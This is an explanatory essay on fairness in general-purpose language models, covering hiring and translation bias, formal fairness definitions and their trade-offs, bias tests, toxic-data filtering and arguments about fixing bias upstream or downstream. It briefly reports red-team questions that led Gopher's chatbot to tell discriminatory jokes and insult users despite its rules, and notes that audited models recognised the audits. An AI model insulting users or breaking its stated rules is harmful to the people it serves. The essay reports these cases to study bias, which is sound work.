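# Can Language Models Be Made Fair Before Their Application Is Known?

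## What does it mean for a language model to be fair?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of text to predict what comes next. With enough training, it can follow written instructions to answer questions, summarise, translate, write code and assess people. A few companies build the largest models, and many other organisations build products on them. Fairness researchers study whether these systems treat or portray people worse because of their sex, race, religion, disability or some other social characteristic.

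Most of the formal tools in that research come from work on systems with a single job, such as predicting who will default on a loan or which defendants will reoffend. A general model can do many jobs. For example, a company might license one to rank job applicants, translate documents and draft email.

Recruiters already use language models to rank applicants, case by case and in large recruitment pipelines, as *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) describes. The applicants never see the prompt, but they have an interest in the better candidate getting the job and in their group not losing out for reasons unrelated to the work. Castleman, Shen and Metevier (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built a large set of resumes in which they knew which candidate was better. Many models could not consistently pick that candidate. When candidates were equally qualified,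 the models did not reliably decline to choose, and they selected candidates from different demographic groups at different rates, occasionally favouring historically marginalised candidates.

In translation, German grammar forces a choice between *der Ingenieur* and *die Ingenieurin* where English has only "the engineer". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the masculine form was 75 times as common in one English-German corpus. If the English leaves the engineer's gender open, neither form is the correct one, so accuracy can't determine which choice is fair. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) found that in such cases Llama 2 and TowerBase chose the masculine about 85% of the time, and TowerInstruct, which is trained to follow instructions, about 75%. *ConGA* (2026) found the same masculine default in both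 systems it covered. A fair system might choose each form half the time, match the real share of women among engineers, or give both forms. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes the same unsettled choice in search results for "CEO".

When a language model helps write an email, the person it may disadvantage is the user. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) calls fairness towards the user "first-person fairness" and fairness towards people whom the system evaluates "third-person fairness". It notes that people may use chatbots more to write their own resumes than to screen other people's. A user can tell the model to compose an email scheduling a review, or can suggest composing it together, and *It's How You Ask* (2026) raises the possibility that phrasing more typical of women gets different help.

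The three jobs can also place conflicting requirements on the same model. A lender may want to keep gender out of its decisions altogether, while someone writing to a colleague about a situation involving gender needs the model to understand its role. Anthis and colleagues add that pregnancy status may be essential to a medical decision. A model with no grasp of gender would therefore be poor at helping doctors or writing such messages, even if it were useful for lending.

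### From training to product

A model is prepared for jobs like these in a series of steps, of which pre-training is the first and by far the largest. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a mapping from a sequence to a vector of probabilities. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over a vast corpus teaches the model grammar, facts, and whatever associations between social groups and occupations the corpus contains.

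Post-training then trains the model to follow instructions and keep to stated standards of behaviour. Trainers show it sample requests with good answers and use judgements about which of several answers is better. Both stages are usually application-agnostic, meaning they use no information about the product the model will be used in.

Adaptation fits the model to one task. An employer might fine-tune the model by training its weights further on the employer's past applications, or might simply write a prompt that describes the vacancy and asks for a ranking. Researchers call the stages before adaptation upstream and the stages after it downstream. Somebody still has to build a product around the adapted model, and decide what score earns an interview and whether a recruiter reads the applications that score lower.

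The provider, which supplies the general model, controls the corpus and the post-training. The deployer, which puts the model to use, controls the prompt, any fine-tuning of its own and the rule that turns an output into a decision. One company can be both, as when a model's maker runs its own chatbot. When the two are separate, an employer that deploys the model cannot change the corpus, and the provider does not set the employer's cut-off. As Bommasani, Khani and colleagues (2021) observe in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, methods for reducing bias therefore need action from different parties depending on the step they target, and they differ greatly in how much of the expensive training they disrupt.

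### Harms, and where to look for bias

The hiring and translation cases can involve different kinds of harm. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as jobs, credit or medical care, between social groups. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise its existence.

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, used this distinction to sort 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty of the papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. In 16% of the papers, the stated motivation mixed the two kinds of harm, usually by suggesting that stereotypes in a model could affect resume filtering, and many of those papers never measured that effect. Newer work, such as that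 of Castleman and colleagues, tests hiring decisions directly, but much of the literature on debiasing (changes meant to reduce measured bias) developed with this gap between motivation and measurement. Blodgett and colleagues also object to treating stereotypes as merely a warning sign of lost jobs. They consider stereotypes harmful in themselves because language helps to keep social hierarchies in place.

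Representational harm is hard to test for without precise definitions. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) provides some. A stereotyping statement presents the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and treats some trait as a mark of genuine membership, as in the claim that gay men are not very masculine. Flattering generalisations count too. A demeaning statement sets a group apart to lower its standing, without making a trait a test of membership. An erasing statement disregards real differences, for instance by denying that bisexuality exists. Corvi and colleagues distinguish these statements, which are things a system does, from the harm, which is an effect in the world. Counting the stereotyping sentences in a system's outputs therefore does not measure how much harm they did.

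Worse help with an email doesn't fit neatly under either heading, and researchers often call it a quality-of-service harm. This kind of harm can become allocative. Bommasani and colleagues discuss speech recognition that works badly for speakers of African American English, who get less use out of a voice assistant and are at a disadvantage when an employer uses the same technology to conduct interviews.

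Because so much depends on where a model is used, researchers distinguish intrinsic bias from extrinsic bias. Intrinsic bias consists of unequal associations with social groups in the general model, apart from any application. Anthis and colleagues recount a well-known early case in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Along the direction that separated "he" from "she", "computer programmer" lay far towards the male end and "homemaker" far towards the female end. Extrinsic bias is unequal behaviour or outcomes in an actual task, such as a lower interview rate for equally good applicants from one group.

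Bommasani and colleagues describe intrinsic bias as latent, because harm occurs only after someone adapts the model and applies it. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) gives the example of a model that handles African American English poorly, which may hurt speakers of the dialect in one application but do no harm in another whose task is to describe plants. Bias transfer occurs when intrinsic bias carries over into the extrinsic bias of an adapted model, and how often this happens is an empirical question.

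### Definitions of a fair decision

Extrinsic bias is easiest to define where a system says yes or no to each person, as in hiring. Let $G$ be an applicant's group, A or B. Let $Y=1$ if the applicant is truly qualified and $\hat{Y}=1$ if the system selects them. Demographic parity requires that both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

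Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, makes the comparison separately among the qualified and the unqualified:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For $y=1$, this equates the true positive rates, the share of qualified people the system selects. For $y=0$, it equates the false positive rates, the share of unqualified people it selects.

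Calibration applies to systems that give each person a probability $S$ instead of a verdict. Among people with a score of 0.7, 70% should turn out to be qualified, in each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B) = s$$

Two further definitions concern individuals rather than group averages. Individual fairness, defined in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), requires that people who are similar with respect to the task receive similar decisions. Counterfactual fairness, defined in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to a different group.

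A selector can satisfy one of these requirements while violating another. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from group A are qualified, and 30 of 100 from group B. The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome, is then 60% for A and 30% for B. A perfect selector picks exactly the 90 qualified people. It satisfies equalized odds, because both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. But it violates demographic parity, with a gap of 30 percentage points between the groups' selection rates.

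Selecting 45 people from each group closes the gap, but even an employer who knows exactly who is qualified must then reject 15 qualified people in A and accept 15 unqualified people in B. Choosing a different common number between 30 and 60 changes how these errors are split between the groups, but the total is still 30.

Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out the perfect selector whenever base rates differ, and that a careless employer can satisfy it by choosing well in one group and at random in the other. But equal selection rates may be desirable in employment or admissions, and in some places law or regulation requires them, as Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Equalized odds also assumes that the record of who is "qualified" is accurate. In a policing example from Kusner and colleagues, arrest records partly reflect where the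 police patrol. A predictor with equal error rates, measured against those records, would reproduce the distortion. An employer whose past performance ratings were prejudiced has the same problem.

Equalized odds and calibration also conflict when selectors make mistakes, as real selectors do. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered scores that are calibrated within each group and added two balance conditions that extend equalized odds to scores. The average score of qualified people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of unqualified people. They proved that all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

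The reason fits in a few lines. Let $x$ be the average score of qualified people and $y$ that of unqualified people, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate $p$, so

$$px + (1-p)y = p, \quad \text{which gives} \quad y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x)$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is 1.5 in group A and about 0.43 in group B, so both equations hold only when $x=1$ and $y=0$, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly satisfy the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. These results hold whether the scores come from an algorithm or a panel of people.

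Chouldechova reached a related result for yes-or-no decisions. Predictive parity requires equal precision, meaning that the share of selected people who are truly qualified is the same in each group. Write PPV for precision, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom the system rejects. Then in any group

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

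If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the selector never accepts an unqualified person. The last row of the table applies the formula to the 200 applicants, with precision at 75% and the false negative rate at 20% in both groups.

| Selector | Selected (A / B) | True positive rate (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Precision (A / B) |
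|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60 / 30 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| 45 from each group | 45 / 45 | 75% / 100% | 0% / 21% | 100% / 67% |
| Imperfect, equal precision | 64 / 32 | 80% / 80% | 40% / 11% | 75% / 75% |

In the last row, an unqualified applicant from group A is more than three times as likely to be selected as one from group B, although being selected means the same thing in both groups.

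Chouldechova wrote about a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating carried the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants went on to reoffend. With base rates that far apart, an imperfect tool with equal precision for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Choosing which inequality to accept takes more than algebra, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

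Translation and email mostly fall outside these formulas, because no fact corresponds to $Y$. Yang and colleagues offer something looser for generated text. Let $f(X_A)$ be the model's output for a prompt connected with group A, and let $m$ be some measure that turns an output into a number. The model is fair by that measure if

$$E[m(f(X_A))] = E[m(f(X_B))]$$

For email, $m$ might measure helpfulness, and for a chatbot, it might measure the absence of insults. If $m$ is 1 for a selected applicant and 0 for a rejected one, the equation is demographic parity again, with the same weaknesses. Yang and colleagues call the equation only one possible definition. Most of the work is choosing $m$, and a good choice for email is of very little use to an employer.

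### Three claims about fair training

A claim that training has made a general model fair can mean at least three things, which need very different evidence.

Calling a language model fair can mean guaranteeing that it will be fair in every use, a claim that a single unfair application would refute. The results of Kleinberg and Chouldechova rule out a guarantee that covers all definitions of fairness at once, since base rates will differ in some application and prediction will be imperfect. They do not rule out a model that meets one suitable definition in each use. Anthis and colleagues think this is unachievable too, because populations, uses and sensitive characteristics combine in too many ways, but they offer a conceptual argument rather than a mathematical proof.

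A more modest claim is that training makes later applications fairer on average. This can be true even if some applications become less fair. If the gap between groups shrinks by 5 points in nine applications and grows by 20 points in a tenth, the average gap falls by 2.5 points, but if the tenth is hiring, job applicants face a wider gap than before. Anyone making the claim has to say which applications they measured and how much weight they gave each one.

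In its weakest sense, "fair training" means training that improves a model's scores on general bias tests. Two common tests are WinoBias, which measures whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype, and BBQ, which contains questions about people from different groups, often with too little information to justify an answer. Anthis and colleagues accept that such tests capture something important about a model's associations, but deny that a good score amounts to fairness.

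Even the score can depend heavily on how the question is asked. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had reported that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for that reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Minority applicants still had an advantage when rated one at a time, but it was about half the size reported earlier, and any penalty in ranking job applicants was also smaller. The models recognised undisguised audits nearly every time. They also favoured whichever candidate was listed first, an effect about as large as any demographic effect in the study.

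## Why might fairness have to wait until the application is known?

A score on a general bias test is hard to interpret when nobody has said what the model is for. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind ran into this problem while testing Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021). They concluded that developers can often deal with harms better after pre-training than during it.

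### Bias measurements in Gopher

Rae and colleagues trained Gopher and five smaller models on the same collection of English text, then tested whether the larger models were less biased. To measure associations between gender and work, they gave each model prompts of the form "The [occupation] was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Bias had no consistent relation to size. Changing "was" to "is" altered the trend, and the bias looked much smaller when they counted only the words "male" and "female" than when they counted a long list of gendered words. On a separate pronoun test, the larger models more often correctly identified whom "he" or "she" referred to, but they still did considerably worse when the right answer went against an occupational stereotype.

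The researchers also had the models complete sentences about people from different countries, races, religions and occupations, and used a classifier to score each completion's sentiment from negative to positive. Some groups got notably lower scores. Completions about Syria, for example, often contained words like "flee" and "escape". Rae and colleagues doubted that a fair model would score the same for every country, because enforcing equal sentiment might erase historical and political context. If we choose sentiment as the measure $m$ in the loose definition of fairness for generated text, satisfying the equation could make the output less truthful.

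The toxicity results were just as hard to call good or bad, because a moderation tool needs a familiarity with abuse that is a hazard in a chatbot. Rae and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion, and they measured this in the models' outputs with an automatic classifier, Perspective API. When a prompt was already toxic, larger models produced more toxic continuations than smaller ones did. But larger models were also better at recognising toxic comments. After seeing 20 labelled examples, Gopher ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 76% of the time, while the smaller models did no better than chance.

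The test on dialects had a clearer meaning. It used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}, \quad L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $L$ is called the loss. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 50 equally likely tokens. At every size, the models had higher perplexity on tweets in African American English than on tweets in the English associated with white Americans. Both figures fell as the models grew, but at about the same rate, so the gap did not close.

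### DeepMind's case for correcting models downstream

Rae and colleagues gave three reasons for dealing with many harms "downstream", meaning after pre-training. One was speed. Pre-training is so expensive that developers seldom repeat it, so mistakes made there last. But developers can quickly redo a later correction when facts or social values change, or when someone finds a better method.

Another reason given for waiting was that the right behaviour depends on the application. A dialogue agent should avoid toxic language, but a translator may need to preserve it, since a polite rendering of an insult is a mistranslation. Rae and colleagues thought it was unclear what it would mean to align a model without knowing how it would be used.

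They also pointed out that one model may play several roles in the same product, such as writing answers and judging which answers are acceptable. It should produce nothing toxic when writing, but it has to recognize toxic text when judging. Correcting the model after its application is known lets a developer fine-tune a separate copy for each role.

The arguments from speed and from multiple roles count against fixing everything in pre-training, but they don't show that fairness has to wait until the application is known. A provider can repeat its general post-training without repeating pre-training, and it can prepare one copy for writing and another for classifying before it has any customers. Only the contrast between the chatbot and the translator implies that the standard of fairness itself depends on the application.

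*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022), a later DeepMind paper, developed that contrast by distinguishing the textual, application and social context of an output. Its example of textual context is a researcher's complaint: "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." The second sentence looks like a threat without the first. Application context matters when, for example, a phrase is acceptable in a news summary but inappropriate in customer service. Social context includes who is speaking, since members of a group may have reclaimed a word that is a slur when anyone else uses it.

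Rae and colleagues listed some harms that developers can tackle during pre-training, including leaks of private information and weak performance for some languages and social groups. They also conceded that whether a harm is best handled downstream is an empirical question. If the later correction fails in practice, the mistake can't be fixed until someone trains the next model.

### Side effects of filtering toxic text

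One mistake they had in mind was cleaning the training text too crudely. The evidence in 2021 came from models that are tiny by current standards. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web pages, and then trained new versions after removing the pages that Perspective API rated most likely to be toxic. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the pages and reduced the share of harmless prompts for which the model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 44% to 17%.

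Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text, more so for some groups than others. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on sentences about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414), but filtering raised the loss more for female actors. Of the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African American English started with a loss of 5.53, against 4.77 for white-aligned English (about 2.1 times the perplexity), and filtering widened that gap.

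The likely cause was the classifier, which tended to give high toxicity scores to harmless text in African American English or about certain identities. After the strictest filtering, 30% of the outputs it still scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", and human raters judged most of the outputs it scored as very likely toxic not to be toxic.

Loss can also hide this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues proved that a filter that always lets through at least a share $\varepsilon$ of a model's outputs can raise the loss per token by at most $-\frac{1}{n}\ln\varepsilon$ on documents of $n$ tokens. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the limit is about 0.05. A filter that treated every mention of a female actor as toxic could therefore barely change the average loss. This means a model can be biased even when the gap in loss is small, though a large gap is still evidence of bias.

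Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. On harmless tweets, one detoxification technique multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for white-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another technique at full strength, perplexity on African American English was almost 400 times that on white-aligned English, compared with about three times before detoxification. Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the labelled comments used in these techniques. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments mention minorities because they target them. A system that learns from these labels treats the dialect and the identity terms as signs of toxicity.

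Rae and colleagues cited both studies as a reason for caution in pre-training. But Xu and colleagues altered GPT-2 after pre-training, so their result shows that biased labels also do harm at a later stage. Harm at that stage is easier to undo, because a developer can discard the damaged copy and go back to the original.

More recent audits suggest the underlying problem has persisted. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English. By their counts, C4's blocklist, which excludes any page containing a listed word, removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a dialect classifier identified as African American English. The classifier is unreliable, though, as native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents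 it had picked out.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models, tested the filtering strategies they describe, and found that filters against harmful content also made vulnerable groups less visible in the data. In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared four such filters with three guardrails, which are models that screen the inputs and outputs of a finished product. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's blocklist accounted for 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged the transgender mentions more often, although a filter based on a list of slurs flagged the cisgender mentions more often. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged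 sentences in a sample of 500, but the sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so this figure does not estimate the filters' usual error rate. The study also did not train any models on the filtered text. Still, the guardrail results suggest that filtering in the finished product instead of in the training data may not avoid the bias.

The claim that a model needs some exposure to toxic text has better support. Welbl and colleagues saw only a modest drop in toxicity detection after strict filtering. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found a clearer trade-off, in which the most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that toxic training data made models more toxic at first but easier to detoxify in post-training, apparently because they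 formed a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. This advantage could shrink with too much toxic data.

None of this rules out improving the training data. Welbl and colleagues thought less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off. Their results are evidence against a particular tool, and keeping harmless text by and about minorities in the corpus would be a different intervention.

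### The portability trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) raise a broader objection in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that it makes no sense to attribute it to software on its own. Computer scientists learn to value code that works anywhere, so a designer may build a "fair" classifier for one setting and expect it to stay fair in another. Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the portability trap.

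The consequences of an error differ between hiring and criminal justice. If a resume screen wrongly rejects someone, that person's application is over, while wrongly passing someone gives the employer a little extra work. In court, wrongly classing a defendant as dangerous can keep them locked up. A balance between the two kinds of error that suits an employer may therefore be wrong for a judge. Even two courts can differ enough in their local concerns that a tool built for one works poorly in the other. Statistical methods exist for adapting a model to new data, but they account only for changes in how people's features and outcomes are distributed, not for changes in who makes the final decision or how it affects people.

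Selbst and colleagues support this with the example of French engineers whose light bulbs and generators, designed for a development project, failed in West Africa. The designers had assumed different electrical ports, and had not considered how villagers would share a generator or how people would meter and pay for electricity. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied the failure, called such assumptions a "script" for the user, built into a device. On this view, a classifier also contains a script, and its assumptions may not hold when the classifier is moved to a new setting.

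Selbst and colleagues argue persuasively against what was then the usual practice of carrying over the label "fair" without checking. They also claim that designing for portability will almost always undo fairness, but a handful of case studies is thin support for that. Better insulation on the wires would have made the French generators safer in both places. A model might likewise have defects that are worth removing whatever the setting, even if removing them doesn't guarantee fairness in any particular one. The trap also threatens corrections made downstream, because a company may adjust a hiring tool for one country and then sell it in another.

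### Arguments that a fair general model is impossible

Anthis and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to language models and reach a stronger conclusion. They argue that meeting even one nontrivial definition of fairness, in the strict sense used for narrow systems, is intractable for a general-purpose model. They base this mainly on sensitive attributes in free text, the treatment of people who produce content, and the number of contexts in which people use the models.

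"Fairness through unawareness", the idea that a system is fair if it never sees a person's sensitive attributes, is hard to apply to text. A lender can delete the gender column from a table, but text has no such column. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the grammar, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Less explicit clues are even harder to remove. For example, people of lower status in a group tend to use more first-person pronouns, and language models can guess an author's age, location and gender from Reddit posts.

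This nearly shows an impossibility, since no editor could remove every such clue from a huge corpus and still have useful text. But it rules out only one definition of fairness, and a weak one. Anthis and colleagues mention the Apple Card, a credit card whose issuer, Goldman Sachs, faced complaints that wives had received much lower credit limits than their husbands. Goldman replied that it did not base decisions on gender. Whether or not the complaints were true, a system can ignore gender and still produce unequal limits through other variables. A model that can infer gender also need not act on it. Demographic parity and equalized odds constrain decisions, so a model can meet them even if it can infer everyone's gender. Waiting for the application doesn't entirely solve the problem either, because the cover letters an employer feeds into the model contain the same kinds of clues.

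The argument about content producers starts from search engines and recommender systems, where fairness usually means giving producers an equitable share of exposure, sometimes adjusted for how relevant their content is. This still makes sense if someone asks a language model for coffee shops in San Francisco, since the shops it names can gain customers. But if someone asks how coffee beans are roasted, the model can answer from what it learned in training without sending the user to any website. No producer then gets any exposure, which satisfies a rule requiring equal exposure even though everyone who wrote about roasting coffee loses out.

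Here a familiar measure no longer tracks what people cared about, which is a good reason to replace it but leaves open whether a fair arrangement exists. Anthis and colleagues themselves suggest treating the company behind the model as another party, one that takes value from the producers. One could then ask whether it owes credit or payment to the people whose text it used. Much of the outcome also depends on product design. A search product that shows its sources and a chatbot that hides them can run on the same model, so this part of fairness to producers has to wait for the application.

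The last argument, from the number of contexts, is the most important. A tool that predicts reoffending usually serves a particular jurisdiction, so its makers can test it on the population there. But a language model's users may come from anywhere, and the web text it learns from does not describe any identifiable population. Other definitions of fairness have a similar problem. Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar two people are, and no single measure suits both lending and medicine. Counterfactual fairness requires a causal account of how a sensitive attribute affects other variables, which is often hard to establish even for one task.

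The number of possible attribute combinations also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, and each use may call for a different subset of attributes. Anthis and colleagues reject the idea of removing every potentially sensitive attribute from the model at once, since that would leave too little information for any task. A developer would instead have to change the relationship between, say, gender and creditworthiness only when the model is assessing a loan, which they describe as infeasible with current methods.

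Having too many cases to check makes fairness difficult, but proving it impossible requires showing that its requirements contradict each other. Suppose a model receives a prompt containing a task description $c$ and details $x$ about a person, and outputs $f(c, x)$. A lender may require that changing the gender in $x$ makes no difference to $f(\text{lending}, x)$. Someone drafting an email about a colleague's pregnancy needs $f(\text{email}, x)$ to take gender into account. These requirements apply to different inputs, so a single function can satisfy both.

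Developers do run into a contradiction if they try to achieve fairness by deleting gender from the representation of $x$ that both tasks share, so the argument is strong against debiasing by removal. It also has force when the prompt omits relevant information. For example, two employers might submit identical prompts about identical resumes even though their applicants have different base rates. On this point, Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair on every data distribution to which it might be applied.

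Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from that theorem, their argument is not mathematical, and they expect the result of a formal analysis to depend on its assumptions. They add that new definitions of fairness, made for general-purpose systems, might avoid the problems they describe. They did not measure how far a real model can partly satisfy the existing definitions. Their argument is therefore compatible with an average improvement in fairness across many uses, and they recommend work on evaluation in specific contexts.

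### The case for acting upstream

Some faults are bad in almost any use. Rauh and colleagues call the relevant standard "capability fairness", which requires a model to perform equally well across groups unless the difference is justified. A model that misunderstands African American English will serve some people worse as a tutor, a translator or a medical assistant. Some applications may never expose this fault, but no application benefits from it. The model's association between women and nursing is different, because a lender would want to suppress it and a historian of the profession might want to ask about it.

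Recent models still have this fault. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compared text from GPT-4o, Llama and Gemma with interviews and tweets by speakers of the dialect. All three models used constructions such as the habitual "be" in "he be driving" less than the speakers in the interviews did, and GPT-4o strongly avoided "ain't". *The Dialect Tax* (2026) concludes that dialect biases persist throughout the development and use of language models.

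Even so, the right repair is not obvious. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English, so a model may need to understand the dialect in nearly every use but write it in only a few. Nor is it clear that adding more of the available text would help. Speakers of the dialect who examined samples from C4 thought that about half of the texts with its features were probably not by native speakers. Some came from corporate social media accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. The speakers judged 29% of the texts inappropriate for a model to generate, although they often disagreed with each other. Deas and colleagues therefore recommend involving speakers in choosing the sources, and warn that collecting text without a community's consent may put the community's privacy at risk.

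A change made upstream can also affect many models at once. C4 supplied a tenth of the text in Gopher's training mix, and Deas and colleagues note that some later corpora include it as well. One decision about the blocklist therefore affected the data for many models, each of which may serve many products. A deployer who discovers the resulting weakness can fine-tune around it, but cannot restore the missing pages to the corpus. If every deployer has to find and repair the same fault, some will not bother. But a bad correction spreads just as widely, and the blocklist was itself meant to improve the data. The overlap between corpora also does not prove that every product built on them inherited the same harm.

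Another reply is that a general model might learn to apply different standards in different contexts. Anthis and colleagues themselves suggest that models that follow instructions may eventually be able to obey a general command to enforce whatever kind of fairness the context requires. An early hint came from Gopher, which Rae and colleagues turned into a chatbot without changing its weights. They began each conversation with a prompt that described the chatbot's role and told it, among other things, to be "respectful, polite, and inclusive". The prompt stopped larger models from responding to toxic input with more toxicity than smaller ones, and for all but the most toxic questions, toxicity tended to fall slightly as model size increased.

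But the prompt was easy to defeat. In a parallel DeepMind study, questions that Gopher itself had generated led the chatbot to recite discriminatory jokes and insult the user. Sometimes it mentioned the rule against a behaviour and then broke it. Models can also apply a standard where it does not belong. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse soldiers and political figures for historical settings where nearly all such people were white men. The prompts specified the setting, so the system had the context it needed, but outsiders could not tell which part of it had gone wrong.

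Anthis and colleagues worry that a model put in charge of fairness could reinforce its own blind spots, including some that its developers share. Such a model can also learn only so much from a prompt. An employer can state that the task is hiring and that equally qualified applicants should have equal chances. But the employer is unlikely to state how qualified the applicants in each group are, or whether past performance ratings were prejudiced, and often does not know.

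## What can be proved about fairness when the later use is unknown?

Using a predictor to make yes-or-no decisions requires a population to apply it to, an outcome to predict, and a rule that turns predictions into decisions. For a hiring tool, these are the applicants, some definition of a good employee, and the cut-off for an interview. The provider of a general model usually knows none of the three in advance. Theorems about fairness in unknown uses differ mainly in which of the three they treat as unknown. Strong guarantees are possible if only the decision rule is unknown. They get weaker if the outcome is unknown too, and almost nothing can be guaranteed if the population can change without limit.

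Nearly all of this theory is about systems that predict one fact about a person, so applying it to a language model requires further argument.

### One clean representation for every classifier

In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) wanted to divide the work between two parties. An impartial party, perhaps a regulator, converts each person's data into a code, and a vendor who sees only the codes builds a classifier. If the codes reveal nothing about group membership, the vendor cannot favour a group even if it wants to. Zemel and colleagues hoped that such a representation would "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier", even for tasks its designers had not foreseen.

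Their system learns a set of prototypes, which are artificial people described by the same attributes as real ones. It assigns each real person to a prototype at random, with a higher probability for prototypes that resemble the person. Training minimises a weighted sum of penalties:

$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y$$

$L_z$ adds up the differences between the groups in how often their members are assigned to each prototype, so reducing it to zero hides group membership. $L_x$ measures how badly the prototypes reconstruct the original data, so minimizing it preserves information for other tasks. $L_y$ measures errors in predicting one outcome the designer already knows about.

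On a fixed population, the idea works. Let $P_A(z)$ be the share of group A with code $z$, and $P_B(z)$ the share of group B. The total variation distance between the groups is

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z |P_A(z) - P_B(z)|$$

A classifier that sees only the code accepts people with code $z$ with some probability $h(z)$ between 0 and 1. The gap between the groups' selection rates is then

$$\left|\sum_z h(z)\,\big(P_A(z) - P_B(z)\big)\right| \le d$$

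The gap is largest when a classifier accepts exactly those codes that are more common in one group. The gap then equals $d$, that group's total excess over those codes. For example, if group A divides 50/30/20 over three codes and group B divides 40/30/30, $d$ is 10 percentage points, and no classifier on these codes can have a larger gap, whatever it predicts.

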